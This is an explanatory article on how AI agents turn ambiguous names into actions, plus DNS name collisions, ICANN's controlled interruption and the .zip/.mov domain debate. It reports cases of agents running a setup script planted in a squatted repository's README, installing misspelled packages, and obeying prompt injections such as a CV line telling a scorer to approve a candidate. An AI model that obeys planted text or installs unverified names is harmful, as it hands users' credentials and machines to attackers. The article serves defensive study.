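# How AI agents turn names into actions: ambiguous filenames, package names and handles on the open internet

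## How does a name in a text become an action?

AI agents are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks for a user, such as opening files, installing software, sending messages and testing websites. Their instructions mostly refer to things by short names, such as report.zip or the name of a software package or company, and an agent has to work out what each name refers to before it acts. A short name can often refer to more than one thing. Sometimes it doesn't refer to anything yet, and whoever registers it first then receives what the agent sends or supplies what the agent installs.

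### Agents, names and lookups

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that stresses a model directing its own process and tool use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents more practically, as systems that pursue goals a user states in ordinary language, with access to tools such as a web browser and much less human oversight than earlier systems had.

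A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request (a tool call), which other code carries out before the result comes back into the conversation. A name from the user's sentence goes into that request as a file path, a package name or a web address. The code that executes the request has no access to what the user meant.

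A reference is a string in text that stands for a particular thing, and resolving it means working out which thing. A namespace is a set of names in which each name points to at most one thing, like the filenames in one folder. Larger namespaces have a registry, a service that records who holds each name. PyPI is the registry for Python packages, and npm is the main one for JavaScript. Each top-level domain, the last part of a domain name such as .com, also has one. On GitHub, where developers publish code in repositories, a repository's name is unique only when combined with its owner's account name, or handle, as in owner/repository. This combination is a full identifier, a name complete enough to leave one candidate.

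When a program opens a web address, it first looks up the domain name in the domain name system (DNS) to get the numeric address of the machine behind it. The lookup usually goes to a server at the internet provider or employer. Unless that server has a recent answer stored, it queries the top-level domain's registry and then the domain holder's name servers. The program then connects to the numeric address and sends an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser uses to request a page, and the machine returns whatever its operator has put there. If nobody holds the domain, the lookup normally ends in an error and the program sends no web request. The registry can still observe most mistaken lookups, even for unregistered domains, according to *Unpacking .zip* (2026), a study of strings that are both file names and domain names. Whoever registers the domain can then see the lookups too, and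 decides what the web request gets back.

A wrong lookup can expose an agent to prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. The US standards body NIST calls it "agent hijacking" when planted text reaches an agent through data it reads and causes harmful actions.

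### Five steps from reading to acting

Suppose an agent receives the request "read notes.md, then install falcon and clone its repository" (copy it to a local machine). The agent has to recognize which strings are references, choose a namespace for each, expand each into a full identifier, look it up, and act, and the number of possible matches can grow quickly along the way.

| Step | "notes.md" | "falcon" | "its repository" |
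|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the reference | a thing to open, or a title mentioned in passing | a product, or the bird | no name at all, only a pointer back to falcon |
| Choose the namespace | files on this machine; files on a shared drive; domain names, since .md is Moldova's country domain | PyPI; npm; the operating system's own packages | GitHub; another code host; a company's internal server |
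| Complete the name | the copy in the project folder; an older copy elsewhere; the website of that name | the package with exactly this name; a longer name containing it; one of several versions | falcon/falcon; some other owner's falcon; somebody's modified copy |
| Look it up | file found or missing; domain answers or does not | package page or "not found" | repository page or "not found" |
| Act | read the contents | download the package, perhaps running its code | copy the files, perhaps read the instructions in them |

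Nothing in the string notes.md marks it as a file. File systems permit nearly every character, so every possible domain name is also a possible file name, as *Unpacking .zip* observes, and an agent can tell the two apart only from context. Here the context is fairly good, because the verb is "read" and the folder probably contains a file of that name. There is less context for falcon. A project written in Python suggests PyPI, but the request doesn't specify a registry.

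Most of the guessing happens when the agent completes the name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied requests like "clone librepods", which name a project but not its owner. People remember project names but forget the accounts that host them, which are often obscure (here, kavishdevar/librepods). A model that was not trained on text containing the owner and project together can still produce a name in the owner/project format, and it looks no different from one recalled from training.

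If an agent chooses the wrong package, it will also misinterpret "its repository". For example, if it picks the wrong falcon on PyPI and then follows the repository link on that package's page, it will reach the wrong repository. The package and repository will match, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

Lookup is the easiest step to miss. An install command queries the registry, downloads the package and may run its code in one tool call, so an agent that goes straight from a guessed name to the command combines looking up with acting. Names don't require this. *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, 2005), the internet standard for web addresses, treats an address as only identifying a resource, without guaranteeing or implying access to it. It also distinguishes "resolution", which means finding out how to reach a resource (a narrower sense than the one used here), from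 "dereference", which means using that route. An agent could stop between the two and look at what it has found.

### Four faults

MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has a general entry for this kind of failure, *CWE-706*. It describes a product that uses a name to access a resource when the name resolves to something outside the intended sphere of control. The entry covers at least four different faults, which are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

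The agent may choose the wrong namespace, for example by treating notes.md as a website. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, calls this a name collision, defined in *NCAP Study 2* as a name used in one namespace that may also be used in another, where users or software may misinterpret it. Collisions between files and domains are as old as the domain name system, since .com was already the ending of executable files on early operating systems. Paraguay's .py and Saint Helena's .sh are also the endings of Python and shell scripts, and .zip domains opened to public registration in 2023. According to *Unpacking .zip*, harm arises mainly when software mistakes a file for a domain, because a stranger can control the domain and respond to the request. In the opposite case, the software opens a file already on the machine, which gives an attacker little opportunity.

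An agent can also choose the right namespace but complete the name incorrectly. For example, it may correctly look for a project called falcon on GitHub but supply the wrong owner. Spira and colleagues sorted such errors by what exists at the wrong address. The owner may not exist, in which case anyone can create the account. The owner may exist but have no repository of that name. Or the address may lead to a real repository that the user did not mean, in which case the clone succeeds and the user gets the wrong code with no error message.

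Agents can also be misidentified. Kumar (2026), in *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems*, examined software that passes tasks between agents using a protocol called A2A. Each agent publishes a card with a human-readable name, which the protocol does not require to be unique. Kumar gave a trusted agent and an attacker's agent the same name in seven open-source implementations. Six delivered the trusted agent's task to the attacker's agent, some because they took the first match and others because a later registration replaced an earlier one. The seventh put both agents on one shared route, where delivery depends on further settings. The attacker's agent must first be admitted to the same system, so not just anyone on the internet can carry out this attack.

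An unclaimed name is one that a text or a model refers to but nobody has registered. A command to install a package by that name fails at first, but the same command may later run a stranger's code, because open registries let anyone take a free name. Squatting means registering a name in the expectation that others will use it when they mean something else. Squatters do register names that models make up, but rarely. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that about 1% of these names had been taken within six months, at least one with malware.

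Finally, a name can change hands. Berners-Lee's standard does not require an address to keep identifying the same resource over time, although most naming schemes aim for that. Domain registrations lapse and projects move. During an experiment by Spira and colleagues, the repository oh-my-opencode was renamed oh-my-openagent after they had finalized their list of correct answers, so they left the affected results out of their totals. A rename like that is harmless by itself, but it becomes a problem if someone else takes over the old name. An instruction that was correct when written can then be wrong by the time an agent follows it. A name that a model remembers from training can also be out of date, because the model's memory doesn't include changes made after its training data end.

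### Existence, identity and permission

An obvious safeguard is to check that the name exists before using it. This catches an unclaimed name only until someone claims it. It does little against the other faults, because in those cases the name usually does exist.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a test of coding models that run on a user's own machine, in which a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names as probably invented. Half of the flagged names did not exist on PyPI. An existence check would have passed the other half, which included pil, where the intended project is Pillow, and faiss, where it is faiss-cpu or faiss-gpu. The flags do not prove bad intent, since the classifier judged names by how suspicious the package's metadata looked, and it also flagged taskgraph, which belongs to a Mozilla project. But they do show that a registered name may not refer to the intended package.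 An attacker can also make an unregistered name pass an existence check by registering it.

To confirm what a name refers to, an agent needs evidence from outside the name itself, such as a link on the project's own website or something the user said earlier. Even strong evidence of identity doesn't establish what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose a user asks an agent to read notes.md, and the agent opens the right file and finds a line asking the reader to email the folder to an outside address. The user asked the agent only to read the file. Likewise, finding the right company's website does not authorise an agent to probe it for weaknesses.

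Kumar measured identity and authority separately. In the client software tested, the attacker's agent received the task meant for the trusted agent, along with any accompanying documents or conversation, but none of the credentials specific to the trusted agent. The implementation with the shared route is more worrying because it attaches the caller's configuration, which may include access tokens, to whatever route the name produces. Kumar advises establishing an authenticated identity before attaching credentials.

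### When a program does the resolving

People have always used incomplete names, usually without trouble. Berners-Lee's standard describes the shortened web addresses on billboards and in newspapers as meant for people rather than machines, on the assumption that the rest can be filled in from context. It also warns that the rules of thumb for completing these addresses are often wrong out of context. A person who lands on the wrong site tends to notice an odd logo and close the tab. An agent may guess a package's name and install it in the same run, with nobody watching.

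Agents do catch some bad names. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes a test in which nine agent configurations set up small projects whose setup files contained wrong package names. Of ten blatant misspellings, only one, a scrambled numpy, was ever installed. But each of the ten names that differed from the real one only in a dot or separator, such as azurecore, was installed by at least one configuration. The agents seem to have checked whether a name looked right, which is a weaker test than stopping to ask where the name came from, as a person might.

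Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake for every user, whereas human typing mistakes vary, and models from different companies share some mistakes. Spira and colleagues asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a command to clone librepods, 100 times each. Five of the six most often answered librepods/librepods, in 76 to 87% of runs. That account did not exist until the researchers registered it for their test. An attacker could therefore catch many users with one free registration, and could register an account named after each newly popular project without first querying the models. These figures come from models answering without tools, and assistants that search the web before cloning do much better.

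The content that a name leads to can also contain instructions, which the agent may follow. David C explains that a language model has no built-in boundary between data and instructions, since it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Spira and colleagues put instructions to run a setup script in the README file of their librepods repository. The script had an innocent name and simulated the theft of passwords and keys. The coding assistant Windsurf cloned that repository in all 20 trials and ran the script in 13. The possible damage depends on the agent's tools, and David C's rule is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them.

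## How does the domain name system deal with names that already mean something else?

Every public DNS lookup depends on one list of top-level domains, the root zone. Root servers answer from copies of this list. If .network is on it, they refer a lookup for any name ending in .network to that domain's registry; otherwise, they answer that the name doesn't exist. ICANN decides which top-level domains go on the list, and it calls adding one "delegation".

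Companies have long given their own machines names with endings that aren't in the DNS root, the official list of top-level domains, since only their own DNS servers had to understand them. An internal mail server might be called mail.acme.corp. This works until ICANN adds the same ending to the root and strangers can register names under it. ICANN's *Name Collision Analysis Project Study Two Report* (2024) counts 885 top-level domains added to the root between August 2014 and June 2021, and finds signs of earlier private use in more than half of them.

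### A leaked lookup, step by step

A company usually gives its computers a DNS suffix, which they add to short names. If the suffix is acme.network and an employee types "payroll", the computer looks up payroll.acme.network. In the office, the lookup goes to the company's own DNS server, which has the address. A laptop outside the office may not reach that server. Of the 24 organizations that reported collisions with new top-level domains to ICANN, eight mentioned remote users or a virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection staff use to reach a company network from outside.

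Suppose ICANN has delegated .network, a stranger has registered acme.network, and an employee at home opens the payroll program before connecting to the VPN.

1. The program asks for "payroll", and the laptop adds the suffix.
2. The laptop sends the lookup to the home internet provider's DNS server.
3. That server asks a root server, which refers it to the .network registry.
4. The registry refers it to the stranger's name servers.
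5. Those servers return the address of a machine that the stranger runs.
6. The program connects to that machine and starts to sign in.

Before the delegation, the lookup would have stopped at step 3 with "no such name", and the program would have shown an error. Neither the company nor the employee has changed anything since.

Encryption offers limited protection here. A program that checks certificates would refuse a machine without a valid one for payroll.acme.network, but the stranger controls acme.network on the public internet and can therefore obtain one. The certificate shows that the stranger controls the public name, but the employee meant a different acme.network.

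A company can run into the same problem without having invented an ending. Many computers keep a list of suffixes to try in turn when looking up a name. An engineer might type db.prod as shorthand for db.prod.example.com, and some systems look up db.prod as typed before adding the suffix. ICANN's *Responses to Board Resolution 2017.11.02.30* (2024) explains that the result a user wants often depends on one or more earlier lookups failing. When .prod was added to the root in August 2014, the first lookup began to succeed. By September, puzzled administrators were posting about it on public forums, and one victim was openly angry with ICANN and Google, which runs .prod.

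ICANN distinguishes three kinds of potential harm and ranks them by severity. Outsiders may see lookups that reveal something private, programs may break because they get an answer where they expected none, or outsiders may intercept the communication itself. Almost all reports to ICANN about new top-level domains concern broken programs. The best-documented interception happened under .name, which had been in the root since 2002.

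### The router setting that sent web traffic to a stranger

Web Proxy Auto-Discovery (WPAD) lets a browser find its organization's proxy, a server that relays web requests, without manual setup. The browser puts "wpad" in front of the computer's DNS suffix, looks up the result and downloads a file naming the proxy to use. If the lookup fails, it drops the leftmost part of the suffix and tries again. Whoever answers the lookup can route the browser's traffic through a machine they choose.

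Some D-Link home routers gave every connected computer the suffix domain.name, which the manufacturer probably intended as sample text for a settings field labelled "Domain Name". Connected computers that used WPAD therefore looked up wpad.domain.name, which anyone could register.

Someone registered the name in June 2012, apparently without exploiting it, and the registration seems to have lapsed four years later. A new holder registered it in September 2017. Within days, people in Brazil reported that their browsers had started using an unknown proxy, and complaints later came from Italy, South Africa and Morocco. Of the 47 collision reports ICANN received, seven were about this name.

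The researchers tested the setup in September and October 2021. They requested the settings file from 56 places in 26 countries. They got an empty file in 50 places and instructions to use the proxy in the other six, which were in five countries. They then sent requests for 500 popular websites through the proxy. It passed encrypted connections along unchanged, though its operator could still see which sites people contacted. When an unencrypted request failed because a site did not exist or did not respond, the proxy sent the browser to a page that led to advertisements. The chief executive of Gransy, the company whose network hosted the proxy, told the researchers that the registration was for a "public proxy project" and that some countries had received the instructions by mistake. Verisign, which runs .name, disabled the name in December 2021.

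The routers had leaked these lookups for years before anyone exploited them. A firmware update could correct the default suffix, but many home routers rarely or never receive one. In a 48-hour sample from 2020, lookups for wpad.domain.name still reached the root servers from as many as 13,000 addresses.

### Breaking things on purpose

ICANN took applications for new top-level domains in 2012, and its Board commissioned the first study of name collisions in May 2013, a year after the application period ended. Interisle Consulting Group examined lookups that reached the root servers during two-day samples in 2012 and 2013. It concluded that almost any new top-level domain carried some risk, and that one that rarely appeared in the data might still be widely used on private networks.

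ICANN deferred .home and .corp indefinitely that October, and did the same with .mail in its July 2014 framework. Most other applicants could proceed if they blocked the names that had appeared in the samples, so that lookups for those names would keep failing. Registries brought 370 top-level domains into the root this way. However, blocking protects only the names in the samples, and it doesn't alert a company whose network is leaking lookups.

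JAS Global Advisors, a consultancy that ICANN hired, proposed making the leaks fail conspicuously before anyone could register the names. This became "controlled interruption", which ICANN has required of new top-level domains since August 2014. For about the first three months, the registry answers every lookup under its new ending with the address 127.0.53.53.

Addresses beginning with 127 always refer to the computer that uses them. A payroll program that receives 127.0.53.53 tries to connect to its own machine, finds no payroll server there and fails, so the data it was about to send never leaves the machine. Administrators often see 127.0.0.1, the usual address of this kind, but 127.0.53.53 stands out in a log and hints at DNS, which uses port 53. ICANN considered pointing the lookups at a real server that could display an explanation, but chose the local address because a real server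 would have received people's misdirected traffic.

An administrator first hears that something has stopped working, perhaps only for staff outside the office. If they look up the failing name by hand, they get the address 127.0.53.53, and a web search for it leads to ICANN. The warning is plainer in other record types. A mail server lookup can return the name "your-dns-needs-immediate-attention", and a text record can point to ICANN's page on collisions.

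ICANN received 34 reports of disruption involving endings that had gone through controlled interruption, and its analysts rated seven as severe and ten as significant. One came from an organization with 30,000 employees in several countries who had trouble reaching their internal network, and another mentioned 1,400 servers in 800 schools. The reporting form was meant only for people suffering "demonstrably severe harm", so less serious cases are probably missing.

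Fewer of them saw the explanation. The analysts surveyed network operators in North America and received 31 replies. Seven respondents had used a suffix under a new ending and run into technical trouble. Five of them never saw 127.0.53.53, one saw it and found it useful, and one saw it but didn't understand it. Most worked out the cause anyway before they had fixed the problem, but two took years to fix it and two still hadn't. A separate web search for the address found 17 public accounts, 13 of which connected it with ICANN, but such a search can only find people who noticed the address. Seven respondents is a very small sample, but the survey result is plausible because an ordinary program reports that it can't connect and doesn't print the address it tried.

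Controlled interruption works only with IPv4, the older system of internet addresses, because the newer IPv6 has no equivalent block of spare local addresses. About 3.5% of Google's users reached it over IPv6 in 2015, and just over 40% did by the time of Study Two. Nearly all of those users also have IPv4, so this limitation affects few machines today.

### What Study Two found

The project's first study, in 2020, recommended against carrying out the next two as planned, on the grounds that controlled interruption had worked and that people had reported only one problem to ICANN from 2017 to 2019. The low number of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 20 new top-level domains entered the root in those three years, compared with 861 between August 2014 and the end of 2016. ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) redesigned the second study on a smaller scale,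 and the Board approved it in 2021.

The analysts measured private use by searching DNSDB, a commercial database that stores successful lookups. Controlled interruption made this possible because every lookup under a new ending succeeds during that period. They looked for traces of particular software. For example, the Chrome browser used to look up three random names at startup, each followed by the computer's suffix, so three random names with the same suffix showed that the suffix was in use. This and two similar methods found 2,762 suffixes under 498 of the 885 new endings. Most endings had one or none, and a few had hundreds.

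Lookups for these suffixes at four root servers fell from 62 million in the two-day sample of 2014 to 3.6 million in 2021. Controlled interruption may well have contributed by prompting companies to change their settings, but the root servers would have received fewer lookups anyway. Once a suffix is in the root, a provider's DNS server stores the location of its registry and stops querying the root for each name. Newer privacy features also hide part of the name from the root servers. The analysts checked for the effect of these features by repeating the work with DNS servers that don't hide names, and found a similar decline for the typical suffix. Their check doesn't account for the effect of storing registry locations, which would have begun between 2014 and 2015, when lookups fell most sharply.

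Some suffixes once used privately now lead to other people's machines. In 2021, the root servers were still receiving lookups for 336 suffixes under which somebody had since set up real addresses. The data can't show whether those lookups came from the old private users or from visitors to the new sites. When the analysts checked automatic-discovery names, such as wpad, under the suffixes they had identified, they found no public addresses.

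The study's main conclusion is that judging a name before delegating it means considering where its lookups come from as well as how many there are. .corp and .home receive far more lookups than the rest. Yet .network, .ads, .prod and .dev all had more than .mail, and ICANN delegated them while it held .mail back. Each of the four drew between three and seven reports, which is a small number, but it suggests that the cutoff was somewhat arbitrary. Investigators traced much of the .corp traffic to Microsoft software that had used "corp" in its configuration, so one company could in principle do a lot to reduce it. They found no dominant source for .home.

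Lookup counts are still useful. Of the 17 endings that drew reports after controlled interruption began, 13 were in the top tenth by number of private suffixes. But the counts don't show whether a failed lookup came from a hospital's records system or somebody's printer. ICANN therefore recommended that a Technical Review Team judge each proposed ending, and that ICANN never reject one on volume alone. It also advised against publishing a list of forbidden names in advance, which an earlier policy group had suggested, because private use keeps changing. Names that fail the review would go on a Collision String List, and applicants could later ask to have them removed.

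### The 2026 round

The Board accepted nearly all of this on 7 September 2024. ICANN's *SSAC Advice on Name Collision Analysis*, a page that tracks the committee's advice, lists one exception, the recommendation to put .corp, .home and .mail through the new review. The decision therefore gave those three names no way to end their deferral.

The new process has four stages. Applicants first check public data on their proposed name. The review team then makes an initial assessment, and a high-risk name needs a plan for reducing the risk. Next, ICANN temporarily delegates the name to observe live traffic. Finally, the team makes a recommendation and the Board decides. Suzanne Woolf, co-chair of the group behind Study Two, described these stages in her part of *Name Collisions*, an April 2026 presentation with Galvin.

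Temporary delegation is the largest change from the 2012 round, when the interruption came after ICANN had chosen the winning applicant. ICANN itself now puts the name in the root and directs lookups to servers it manages. Those servers receive lookups for that one ending only, including the parts of names that privacy features hide from the root servers. Their answers are set to expire from other DNS servers' caches after 60 seconds, so repeated lookups keep arriving and the counts are more realistic. Study Two proposed four ways of answering the lookups.

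| Method | What the affected program gets | What ICANN's servers receive |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | An answer that the name has no address, which most programs treat like "no such name" | Lookups |
| Controlled interruption | 127.0.53.53, so the connection fails inside the machine | Lookups |
| Visible interruption | The address of an ICANN server that refuses the connection | Lookups and connection attempts |
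| Visible interruption and notification | The same, except that unencrypted web requests lead to a page about collisions | Lookups, connection attempts and the contents of web requests |

Only controlled interruption has been used before. The first method lets ICANN measure a problem without causing one, but it does not alert the affected company.

### Privacy, cost and faked traffic

The people whose computers leak lookups don't know it, so nobody can ask for their consent. The last two methods in the table make those computers send information that would otherwise have stayed on them. ICANN's own staff submitted a privacy review of these methods during the public consultation, and Rubens Kuhl, another commenter, thought it made a strong case against ever using the fourth. The study group replied that it had only described possible methods, that ICANN should choose among them under a data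 protection policy, and that its design would not store the contents of web requests. Woolf argues that failing to assess collisions properly is a greater risk to privacy than assessing them. That seems right about assessment in general, given what happened with WPAD, but it is a weaker defence of the fourth method, since ICANN can measure a good deal with the first while exposing very little.

The staff also warned that the recommendations would require more resources than the 2012 approach and might delay the round. Com Laude, a company that manages domain names for businesses, complained that a later draft had dropped the estimates of how long each stage would take. It also wanted the collision review to happen before applicants spent money on legal objections and rival bids. The final report urges ICANN to publish time frames as soon as possible but doesn't include any.

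Faked traffic may be the hardest problem to solve. In 2012 everyone could assume that collisions were accidents. Applicants now know that collisions can cause a name to fail, so a competitor could flood the DNS with lookups for that name to make it look dangerous. The proposed remedy is to keep a long-term archive of lookups, in which a sudden increase would stand out, and to rely on the review team's judgement. ICANN concedes that a determined attacker who started early enough could hide the manipulation in the baseline. Refusing to reject names on volume alone should help, because fake lookups are much easier to produce than real harm, such as a company's payroll system failing.

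### Names that nobody can register

A simpler protection is to reserve certain names permanently so that nobody can register them. In 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, set aside .test for testing, .example for documentation and .invalid for names that are obviously meant to fail. It also reserved example.com and a few similar domains, which is why they appear in so many manuals. In July 2024 ICANN's Board reserved .internal for private networks, so a company can name its machines under acme.internal without the risk that a stranger will later register that name on the public internet.

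Reserving .internal doesn't stop queries for private names from leaking. A laptop at home will still send a query for payroll.acme.internal to its internet provider, and the provider or a root server's operator can still see it. In December 2023, .internal was already the most requested non-existent ending at the root servers that ICANN manages, with 288 million lookups a day. But those lookups will keep failing, so nobody can collect the traffic that would follow if they succeeded.

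It also takes time for people to start using reserved names, and ICANN expects little immediate benefit. Old networks keep their existing suffixes, and writers still invent addresses that only look fictional. Some AI developers have found that when they invent a company for a security test, its plausible .com address is not guaranteed to be unused.

### What carries over to packages and accounts

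Most of what DNS operators learned about failed lookups applies wherever people can register names. Software may already depend on a name returning "not found". Package registries and code hosts can count failed lookups, as the root servers can, and could hold back names that many people request by mistake. Their counts would have the same weaknesses, including the fake requests. Reserved names would also work in any registry, since package documentation needs safe example names as much as network documentation does.

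Registries outside the domain name system could also use controlled interruption, making a contested name fail with an explanation for some months before releasing it. The survey suggests putting the explanation in the error message itself, where 127.0.53.53 seldom appeared. An AI agent usually reads the errors its tools return, so such a message might help it more than the address helped the surveyed administrators.

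The review process is harder to copy. ICANN can keep .corp out of the root for more than a decade because there is only one root that matters and new endings arrive in occasional, slow rounds. PyPI and npm each control their own names, but no authority over both of them and GitHub can stop a name from meaning different things in each. The two registries also accept new names within minutes, which leaves no time for a team to review them. The DNS measurements capture only names that software looks up, so they would give little warning of collisions with filenames, such as .zip's.

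Even within DNS, the central review covers only the last part of a name. It would not have stopped anyone from registering wpad.domain.name, since .name was already in the root. ICANN's definition of a collision also excludes a domain that lapses and goes to a new owner, because the name stays in the same namespace. Package names and GitHub accounts are much more like second-level registrations than top-level domains. People register them cheaply and in large numbers, and usually nobody checks beforehand who else might be using the name.

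## Are .zip and .mov domains dangerous?

Google has run the .zip and .mov top-level domains since 2014, but at first it didn't let the public register names under them. Google opened both to the public on 3 May 2023, along with six others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity experts flag potential risks affecting new top-level domains* (2023). Both are also file extensions, .zip for compressed archives and .mov for videos, so anyone could now buy a web address that matched the name of someone else's file.

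Security researchers argued about this for weeks, mostly without data. The first measurements of software mistaking .zip files for websites came in April 2026. They show that it happens, but they don't show that attackers have gained much from it.

### The 2023 dispute

The critics worried mainly about auto-linking, in which software turns text that looks like a web address into a clickable link. If someone emails "the pictures are in photos.zip", the email program may link photos.zip to a website of that name, and the recipient may click it expecting the attachment. One commenter on Terence Eden's blog post *the new zip tld is going to cause some problems* (2023) thought that a simple switch would fix the software, but that people who can't see where a link leads would have more trouble.

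Critics also expected misleading web addresses. Browsers treat anything between https:// and an @ sign as login details and ignore it when choosing which site to contact. So `https://box.com@file.zip` leads to file.zip, not to the file-sharing service Box. The security researcher Bobby Rauch, whose post Dark Reading covered, combined this with characters that look like slashes to make an address that seemed to download an archive from GitHub but could lead to an attacker's site. A real slash would not work because it ends the site's name. An Ars Technica report that Proofpoint reposted gives an address that leads to Google with a real slash and to Bing with a fake one. The trick works with any domain ending, but .zip makes the end of the address look like an ordinary file.

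The third worry was that lookups would leak file names. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, searched its DNS data after the launch and found lookups for .zip names that contained project names, contract numbers and personal details. From one name, beginning "Hsbc_tradinghub_equity_orders", a reader could guess at a business relationship, and another included the old version number of a program a company was using. An attacker who owned the right domain could sort such lookups by company and write a convincing phishing email about a real file. Talos reported that lookups can happen even without a link, because when people searched in Windows Explorer for a .zip file that wasn't there, Explorer would search online and might open the domain.

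Google responded that confusion between domain names and file names was not new. In a statement quoted by TechTarget, it noted that 3M uses command.com for its Command products, although command.com is also the name of an important MS-DOS program. Google said that existing protections such as its Safe Browsing service, which warns people about dangerous sites, would also cover .zip, and that it could suspend or remove malicious domains.

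Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, gave a more detailed defence in *New TLDs* (2023). He pointed to .sh and two more country domains that are also file endings, Poland's .pl (Perl files) and Serbia's .rs (Rust files). He doubted that ordinary people often type file endings in messages. He also thought .zip domains would barely add to the confusion over web addresses, since people already can't read addresses reliably and ".zip" could already appear in almost any part of one.

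The comparison with .com is weak. The Cloud Security Alliance called it tenuous because hardly anyone still uses MS-DOS, and Lawrence himself acknowledged that people rarely see .com files now. Shell and Perl scripts are a better precedent, but mainly for programmers, because most office workers have never emailed a shell script, while nearly all have emailed a .zip file.

Lawrence also pointed out that .zip and .mov are on browsers' list of top-level domains whose sites they open only over an encrypted connection. This stops anyone from tampering with the traffic in transit, but as with acme.network, a stranger who owns the domain can get a valid certificate. A more useful side effect of requiring certificates is that issuers publish each one in a public log, where security companies can spot a suspicious new name at once. A file name may still leak before the encrypted connection begins,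 because the DNS lookup comes first.

The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Lawrence and an expert who defended the domains to TechTarget both agreed that auto-linking software should probably skip .zip and .mov. Lawrence pointed out that Gmail linked only 534 of the 1,479 top-level domains that existed then.

They disagreed more about whether to block the domains outright. The security researcher Johannes Ullrich advised companies to block both, telling IT Brew, "There is no active, good use of these domains" (*How Google’s .zip domains help phishers*, 2023). The SANS Internet Storm Center suggested blocking .zip until its usefulness became clear. Talos thought this would work only while few legitimate sites used the ending. Some people also wanted .zip and .mov removed from the Public Suffix List, which browsers use to tell which sites have separate owners. The list's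 maintainers refused because removal would break legitimate sites, according to CircleID's *new google domains spark cybersecurity concerns* (2023).

### What people did with the domains

The internet security company Netcraft found phishing sites on .zip within weeks, at names such as microsoft-office.zip. Of the 71 domains that redirected to YouTube videos, 48 were pranks that led to a Rick Astley song. Netcraft also checked about 600 .mov domains and found no fraud.

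The feared surge in attacks didn't happen that year. Netcraft's *zip TLD*, a follow-up six months later, counted 16,705 registered .zip domains, three times as many as before, and reported that not much had changed. The DNS Research Federation had calculated after about two months that 0.20% of .zip domains were abusive, compared with 0.22% globally and 0.06% for European country domains.

Those figures are old, and domain abuse in general is now very common. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* reports that 10% of the generic domains registered in 2025 were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. This rate isn't directly comparable to the earlier ones because Interisle counted only new registrations and followed them for longer.

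Abuse rates also miss one of the critics' three worries, that someone will register a likely file name as a domain and quietly record the lookups. A domain gets onto a blocklist when somebody notices phishing or malware there, but this kind of domain has only a blank website, so nobody sees anything to report.

### Which mistakes are harmful

*Unpacking .zip*, the April 2026 study, begins by working out every way in which software could confuse a file with a domain.

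| What the user meant | What the software opens | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file on the user's machine | A domain | file.zip | The file's name leaks; a stranger's page may deceive the user, attack the browser or start a download |
| A file on a website | A domain | box.com@file.zip | The same, and the download seems to come from a trusted site |
| A domain | A file on the user's machine | command.com | Little, unless a harmful file is already there |
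| A domain | A file on a website | None | Cannot happen, because domain names can't contain a colon or slash |

A stranger can answer a request only in the first two rows. In the third, an attacker would first have to get a harmful file onto the machine.

Attackers have sometimes managed that. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's post *Security Risks of New .zip and .mov Domains* (2023) pointed out that people had spread malware as .com programs whose names looked like harmless websites. Coding agents may be more exposed to this than people are, since they routinely copy strangers' repositories onto their machines, and those repositories can contain files with names that look like domains. The third row is still the safer direction, but it is less safe for an agent than it appears in the table.

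### Lookups that failed

The researchers then looked for confusion in DNS records from a large North American internet provider, covering January to October 2024. They concentrated on lookups for domains that didn't exist, since nobody has a good reason to make one, whereas a lookup for a registered .zip domain may well come from someone who wants that website. They picked out by hand the names that most resembled files.

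The provider's customers had looked up tvmt11-flex-ota-2023_04_14-10_19_39-signed.zip 15,923,035 times. It appears to be a firmware update for some device ("ota" usually means "over the air"). The other examples had far fewer lookups: 331,810 for gitlab.zip, 59,773 for another firmware file, 7,709 for crowdstrike-hotfix.zip and 116 for what looks like a game add-on.

The 15.9 million lookups of that firmware name probably came from faulty software on devices, not from people typing it. There may not be many such devices, since about 40 of them retrying once a minute for ten months would produce that total. The data include only the number of lookups, so we can't tell how many devices made them. The larger risk is that someone could register the name, because the devices might then contact that person's server for an update. The word "signed" suggests that they would check the file's digital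 signature and reject a fake, but we can't tell from the lookups whether they do.

The smaller numbers are ambiguous too, because a security analyst who saw crowdstrike-hotfix.zip in a suspicious email might look it up deliberately. The published data are only a sample of names from one provider, so nobody can use them to estimate how common the problem is across the internet.

### How seven apps treated the same text

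Next they tested 2025 versions of WhatsApp, Telegram, Snapchat, Instagram, Messenger, Gmail and Outlook. The first test checked which ordinary addresses each app linked, and the second checked whether it would link endings that don't exist, such as .lx. All seven passed both, so the apps evidently work from a list of real top-level domains rather than linking everything with a dot in the middle.

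The third test used box.com@file.zip. Without https:// in front, most of the apps treated it as an email address. With https://, Messenger and Instagram correctly linked it to file.zip but showed a preview of box.com. A link preview is a title or picture that software displays after fetching the page, and people tend to trust it as a sign of where the link goes. The researchers think that the app made the link while a Meta server made the preview, and that the two parsed the address by different rules. The flaw, which Meta has since fixed, affected every domain ending, so blocking .zip would not have prevented it.

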